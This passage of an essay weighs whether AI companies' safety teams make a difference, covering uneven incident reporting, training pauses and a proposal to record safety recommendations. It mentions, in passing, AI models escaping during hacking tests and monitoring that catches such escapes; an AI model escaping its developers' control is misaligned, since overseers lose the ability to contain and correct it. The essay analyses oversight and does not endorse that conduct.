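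That might suggest that safety teams make little difference, but it might also reflect how hard each company looked for incidents. More frequent tests of hacking abilities give models more chances to escape, and better monitoring catches more of the escapes. If a careless company reports no incidents, its models may be harmless or its staff may not have checked. Meta may also have changed since 2024, and the companies differ in size, products and model abilities.

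Comparing one company at different times isn't much more informative. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, more than two years after it dissolved the superalignment team, but there is no sign that losing the team led to the pauses. Its models had become far better at hacking in the meantime, and it had just broken into another company.

The cases the public hears about are also unrepresentative. A company has good reason to announce a pause, which makes it look responsible, but little reason to announce that managers overruled a safety researcher. Some successes also go unreported, such as when a researcher talks a colleague out of a dangerous experiment in casual conversation. Both kinds of unreported case could be common.

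Companies could remove some of this uncertainty by recording each recommendation to delay or stop something before managers decided on it, and letting an outsider count how many they followed. Ray Kidder's estimates of how many nuclear tests were needed for safety gave Congress a similar check on the weapons laboratories. Even a complete record wouldn't show how much the safety team sped up the company by making customers, recruits and regulators more comfortable.
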